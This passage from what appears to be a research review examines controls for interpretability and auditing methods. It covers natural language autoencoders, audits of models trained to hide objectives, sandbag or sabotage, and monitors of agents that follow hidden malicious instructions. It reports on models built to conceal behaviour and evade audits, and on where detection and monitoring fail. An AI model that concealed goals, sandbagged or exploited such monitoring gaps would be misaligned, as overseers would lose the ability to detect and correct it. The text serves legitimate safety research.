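Their example is a description with two claims, that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to find the right activation from the words alone. If so, the second claim could be missing or false without lowering the score. If the second claim does affect the score, it gets credit for moving the estimate closer to the activation, whether or not it is true. Similarly, a component label can predict activity without correctly describing the component's effects.

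The argument applies to the most prominent use of NLAs, detecting when a model suspects it is being tested but does not mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the response if any of them referred to a test. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, checking 50 per response would falsely flag about 5% of responses.

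Ordinary coding sessions served as a negative control under the same rule. The method flagged 2 of 50 sessions, both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which the model never mentioned being tested. The comparison supports the method, but 2 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%, so evaluations flagged at rates only slightly above 5% may not differ from ordinary use.

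Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also made the evaluation prompts more realistic, which tended to lower the rate. When they steered the model towards or away from awareness of being tested, the rate changed in the expected direction. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. They object that this state might represent artificial prompts or the typical format of a benchmark, in which case it would respond to the changes in the same way. None of the experiments shows that the state is a belief about being tested.

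Interventions can provide stronger evidence. In one experiment, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Claude usually gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the NLA's description to say that even numbers were penalised, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's activations. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector instead.

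Šekrst and Geld reply that the added vector may act like a new instruction, so the effect does not prove that the original description correctly identified a belief. A further control, adding the same vector when the prompt contains no reward, could separate these explanations. If Claude still avoided even numbers, the vector would be introducing the idea instead of altering one that was already there.

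They recommend separating claims that identify an activation from claims about its role, and treating claims about its role as hypotheses until an intervention has tested them. If editing a claim does not change the reconstruction, the score provides no support for the claim. If the reconstruction does change, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the original and edited reconstructions and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already recommend checking findings by other methods. Šekrst and Geld are concerned that, for strategic deception or hidden goals, the true answer is available only in models that researchers have deliberately trained to have them.

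### Where the match with component labels fails

Most controls for labels have a counterpart for verbalizers, but the counterparts have weaknesses of their own.

| Control for labels | Counterpart for verbalizers | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Another component's label | The description of another activation | Activations from the same document share content, so they are not a clean negative control |
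| Near-miss passages | Descriptions of closely related texts | The test covers only the detail that distinguishes the two texts |
| Random weights | A model that sees only the text, or a target that never learned the facts | The model answering the questions keeps its own knowledge, so it can do as well as the real system or better |
| Components with a known function | Facts taught only to the target | The target may know a fact without representing it in the activation under study |
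| A label made deliberately wrong | A description with one claim changed | The reconstructor judges the change by its effect on the activation, not by whether the claim is true |
| A different scorer | An independent reconstructor | Private codes are a new risk, because an ordinary scorer does not train together with the explainer |

The problem with activations from the same document is easy to overlook. For one control, Dingeto compared a probe's predictions with the next row of the dataset, which often came from the same document. The control scored 0.163 instead of zero. Comparing rows half a dataset apart brought the score back to chance.

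The random-weights control is the hardest to transfer. The parts of an NLA start as copies of the target, so randomising the target would leave no language model to write the descriptions. Researchers could instead train an ordinary language model to describe a random network's activations. Those activations still identify the words in the input, so the model might describe the text quite accurately. Comparing its descriptions with those of a trained network's activations would show how much of an NLA's performance depends on what the target learned.

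Another difference is that researchers can test a doubtful label on any number of new passages, whereas a doubtful description concerns an event that happened once. The closest substitute is to describe the activations at neighbouring tokens and look for claims that recur. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that recurring claims are more likely to be true. But neighbouring activations come from the same text, and the same verbalizer describes them all. A verbalizer that infers a person's country from their name could repeat the same error at every token, so ten matching descriptions are much weaker evidence than ten independent tests.

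## The same controls for graders of audits and stated reasoning

Descriptions from a verbalizer often serve as evidence in an audit, an investigation into whether a target model is hiding a behaviour. The investigator, either a person or a language model agent, questions the target, may read its activations with tools such as SAEs and NLAs, and reports the findings. A language model often grades the report, so audits need many of the same controls as label scores.

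Researchers usually plant a behaviour in a model so that they know what an audit should find. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams of researchers to find it. This exercise is a positive control, which tests whether investigators can find a hidden objective when there is one. It does not measure how often they would report one in a model that has none.

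### False alarms on clean models

Suppose an invented audit covers 100 models with a planted behaviour and 100 clean models, which had similar training but with nothing planted. The investigator flags 80 of the planted models. A detection rate of 80% sounds good, but if the investigator also flags 60 of the clean models, its balanced accuracy is:

½ × (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.6

Flagging every model without examining any would score 0.5. If one model in ten had a hidden behaviour, a flag from this investigator would raise the probability that a given model has one from 10% to only 13%. If the investigator flagged 5% of clean models instead of 60%, a flag would raise that probability to 64%.

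Some benchmarks measure only detection. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and submitted ten predictions, and a language model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. Using only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Every model had a planted behaviour and the agent was told to identify it, so this success rate does not measure false alarms. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* similarly reports that 7 out of 10 planted behaviours were detected.

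An agent allowed ten predictions can also match a behaviour by luck. If it submitted the same ten common concerns for every model, it might match 4 of the 14 behaviours and so score 29% without examining any model. Researchers could detect such guessing by scoring each report against a different model's behaviour, because a fixed list would score just as well against the wrong model.

Two blind audits did include clean models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a team to identify which of five models were sandbagging, or concealing their true abilities on tests. In the first phase, the team flagged all three benign models and missed one of the two sandbaggers. An opposing team had trained harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives, into two of the benign models to attract suspicion. Such models are a harder test for auditors than ordinary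 clean ones, just as near misses are a harder test for labels.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had better results in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, which tested three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two benign ones. A human auditor working with an automated agent classified all five correctly. However, the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, and the agent's own summary and average scores exposed only one of them.

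Neither audit had enough clean models to estimate a false-alarm rate. Flagging three out of three clean models is compatible with a true rate as low as 37%, and flagging none out of two with a rate as high as 78%.

The choice of clean model also matters. Treutlein and colleagues used benign models that were versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extra training, and these misbehaved more than the production model. Two of the three saboteurs had average scores similar to those of the benign models. All three saboteurs would have stood out next to the production model, but so would the benign models. A researcher who used the production model as the only control could have concluded that the scores detected sabotage when they mostly detected general misbehaviour.

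*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) included one clean model among eight. It compared an existing adapter with a new one, where an adapter is a small set of extra weights that gets a model to describe its hidden behaviour. Across all eight models, 59% of responses with the existing adapter named a wrong distinctive behaviour, compared with 29% with the new one. On the clean model, most of the existing adapter's wrong answers were invented quirks.

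Their main score counts a prompt as a success if any of five responses is right. Applied to false alarms, the same rule would be costly. If a clean model invented a quirk in 20% of its responses, independently each time, the share of prompts with at least one invented quirk would be:

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

### Investigators without the tool

Audits can also test interpretability tools, but only by comparison with the same investigator working without them. In AuditBench, the best tool had another language model write varied text for the target to continue, and it raised the investigator agent's success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%. Steering the target towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3%. The steered models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

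SAEs gave little benefit overall, although they helped in some cases. On one set of models, the agent detected opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs without extra tools and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, but in 15 of 16 with a tool that only varies the prompts.

Tools may look more useful than they are when they are tested on planted behaviours. Narrow training can leave concepts in a model's activations that are unrelated to the prompt, so an investigator can simply look for whatever seems out of place. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested tools on behaviours that nobody had planted.

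In one example, a function called randomNum had parameters named "max" and "min", and Gemma-3-27B misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it did so in only 1 of 30. They collected many such experiments and asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether each edit would change the behaviour substantially. The edits that had made little difference were also plausible candidates, because an earlier agent had thought them worth testing.

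The predicting agent either saw only the transcript or could also use one of three tools: an NLA, an SAE with automated labels, or an activation oracle (a verbalizer that answers questions). None of the tools helped. Across the settings tried on Gemma, they changed AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero.

The tools' output usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit changed, but the NLA's output included a causal link between them for only 0.6% of the edits that had worked. An accurate description of an activation can therefore fail to explain the behaviour.

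Anyone with access to the model could answer these questions by running the edited prompt. The tools might do better on causes that no prompt edit can isolate, such as an unspoken suspicion of being tested, but their answers would be harder to check.

Karvonen and colleagues also tried a baseline with no transcript. They took four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had investigated with NLAs, described each one without giving its cause, and asked two older Claude models to guess the cause. For every behaviour, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. An investigator might therefore have thought of the right explanation without an NLA, but would still have had to choose between the guesses.

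### Three audit tests for NLAs

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built three tests that resemble audit tasks, using NLAs for the small model Qwen3-8B.

The latent knowledge test covers things a model may pick up from a text but cannot reliably state: a blogger's age group, the period a book dates from, and an essay writer's native language. The baseline is Qwen reading the text itself. Bazzani and Mossing worded the questions in 32 ways, and Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions instead of the text for almost every wording.

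Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the NLA would have shown a smaller improvement over a text-only baseline that used a stronger model. Some of the descriptions' accuracy may also come from the verbalizer's training, which began with summaries written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Giving the same training to a copy of Qwen that reads text instead of activations would show how much.

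In the test of hint influence, Qwen receives 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the correct option, followed by one with the square beside a wrong option. The NLA describes the activation at the last square, and a judge estimates whether the hint caused Qwen's mistake. In 438 cases, Qwen chooses the marked option but answers correctly without the hint. In another 438 cases of similar difficulty, it gives the same wrong answer with or without the hint. Because Qwen is wrong in both groups, a description that reveals only the mistake doesn't help the judge distinguish them.

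The fabrication test uses 62 clerical tasks that are impossible because some information is missing. Bazzani and Mossing kept the cases in which Qwen made up the missing information without saying so, and a judge checked whether NLA descriptions of that passage indicated that Qwen had made something up. The false-positive rate on transcripts with no fabrication was about 1%. If that rate applies to single descriptions, an auditor who read 48 per transcript and acted on any warning could wrongly flag up to 38% of transcripts that contain no fabrication. Scores on this test varied too much between training runs to be used for comparing NLAs.

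Scores on all the tests that Bazzani and Mossing tracked rose during the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the NLAs got worse at identifying a book's period and at revealing how Qwen solved mathematics problems, while scores for hint influence and bloggers' ages stayed flat. A developer who chose the NLA with the best reconstruction could therefore pick one that is worse for some audits.

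A description can help reconstruction just by quoting the text. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description, and it explained 64% of the variance. An NLA that received the activations of 12 tokens reached about 80%, and its descriptions copied an average of 11 tokens in a row.

### Faithful and plausible reasoning

A model's written reasoning is also an explanation of its behaviour, and it can be convincing but wrong. Šekrst and Geld compare it to the output of an NLA, because in both cases a model has learned to produce text alongside a process, and people may mistake that text for a report on the process.

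A common test of stated reasoning adds a hint to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". If the model answers B with the hint and C without it, the hint changed the answer, and reasoning that mentions only the merits of B is unfaithful. A grader who sees only the hinted version can judge whether the reasoning is plausible, but needs the version without the hint to judge whether it is faithful. The test should also include questions that the model answers with B even without the hint, because otherwise a model that always attributed its answers to the hint would get a perfect score.

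Other tests change or delete a step of the reasoning and let the model continue from there. If the answer changes accordingly, the step probably mattered. But restarting a model halfway could itself affect the answer, so the control is to restart it with the original step in place. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) includes a similar check on agents that follow malicious instructions hidden in what they read. Restarting the agents from their own unedited reasoning did not significantly change how often they complied.

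A model's explanation of its own behaviour can also be right without coming from private access to its internal states. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. They also trained each model on the same data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so they found no evidence that either model used private access to its own states.

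In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) made it easy to tell faithful explanations from those that are only plausible. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule. Some models learned to give the true rule as their reason, some learned to give a false rule based on entirely different facts, and some were not trained to give reasons. An investigator saw ten of a model's decisions and predicted others.

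| Evidence | True reasons | No training in reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Decisions and the model's reasons | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Decisions and labelled SAE latents | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Decisions and gradient-based relevance scores | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |

The true reasons improved predictions by almost 9 percentage points, while the false ones did not help, even though they sounded just as confident. A grader who rated only how well the reasons were written could not have told them apart.

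The table also shows why a tool needs more than one baseline. The gradient-based method, which estimates how much each fact affected the decision, scored 4 to 6 points higher than the ten decisions alone. But when the models gave true reasons, asking them worked at least as well. Labelled SAE latents added nothing in any condition. Zhong and colleagues found that scores from the SAEs did not separate facts in the rule from irrelevant ones.

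These models gave their reasons after deciding, so the experiment tests explanations of a decision, not reasoning that leads to one. The rules were also much simpler than most real motives.

### Language models as judges

Most of these tests use a language model to grade the answers, and such graders can reward qualities unrelated to correctness. One control is to submit an answer with no content. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, monitors read the start of an agent's reasoning and predicted whether it would comply with a malicious instruction. When they received none of the reasoning, every text monitor had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, which is the expected score when all the runs being compared start from the same point. Any other score would have meant that the monitors were getting information about the outcome from another source.

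For an audit, the content-free answer could be a report that fits almost any model, such as "the model is sometimes inconsistent and may not be fully candid". If the judge gives this report credit, part of every other report's score may also come from vague statements.

Training against a judge can make this problem worse. Bazzani and Mossing rewarded NLAs throughout training for claims that a judge found accurate. The descriptions contained fewer false claims, but apparently because they became vaguer. Using the reward only for a final 50 steps worked better. However, Claude Opus 4.8 both gave this reward and graded the final accuracy, so some of the improvement may be specific to that judge. Grading by a different model or by people would help test this.

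When a judge compares two explanations, researchers should present them in both orders. Suppose explanation A wins 70 of 100 comparisons when it comes first and 50 of 100 when it comes second. Its average win rate is 60%, and the 20-point difference is due to the order. A researcher who always put A first would have measured 70%, doubling its lead over an even split from 10 points to 20.

Agreement with human graders needs a correction for chance. Suppose a person and a judge each flag 10 of 100 audit reports, and both flag the same three. They agree on those three and on the 83 reports that neither flags, or 86% of the total. But if each had flagged 10% of the reports at random, they would agree 82% of the time:

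0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

κ = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so agreement here is weak despite the 86%.

Kutsyk and Zieliński checked their judge against six independent raters. The existing adapter made twice as many wrong claims as theirs according to the judge, but only 1.3 to 1.7 times as many according to the raters. The raters also agreed with the judge on only about 30% of the reports it had classed as describing a general tendency rather than just paraphrasing the training examples.

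### Which controls carry over

| Control for labels | Counterpart for audits and stated reasoning | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Another component's label | A report scored against another model's behaviour | Yes, if the behaviours are different enough |
| No label | An investigator without the tool or the stated reasons | Yes |
| Near-miss passages | Clean models with harmless oddities | Yes, but someone has to design the oddities |
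| Components with a known function | Planted behaviours | Yes, but they may be easier to find than natural ones |
| Random directions | A reporting method that uses a random direction | Only if the method uses a direction |
| Random weights | The same model before it acquired the behaviour | Only if researchers know when it did |

A language model with random weights produces gibberish, so it has no behaviour to audit and no reasoning to grade. For a planted behaviour, researchers can use earlier checkpoints as the control instead. Kutsyk and Zieliński trained a model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a certain marker, and fitted their adapter at five points during training. While the model still mostly ignored the marker, at most 8% of prompts led to a correct report. Once the model had largely learned the behaviour, more than half did. The adapter was trained on the same data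 each time, so it was not just repeating that data. Its reports also depended on the direction they had calculated for the behaviour, since a random direction led to no correct reports.

A behaviour that nobody planted may have no known starting point. The closest substitute is a prompt on which the same model does not show the behaviour, such as the one with Gemma's renamed parameters. If a tool gives the same explanation for both prompts, it has probably not found the cause. If the explanations differ, the tool may only be responding to the new names. Researchers therefore also need an edit of the same size that leaves the mistake in place, such as renaming the parameters "upper" and "lower".
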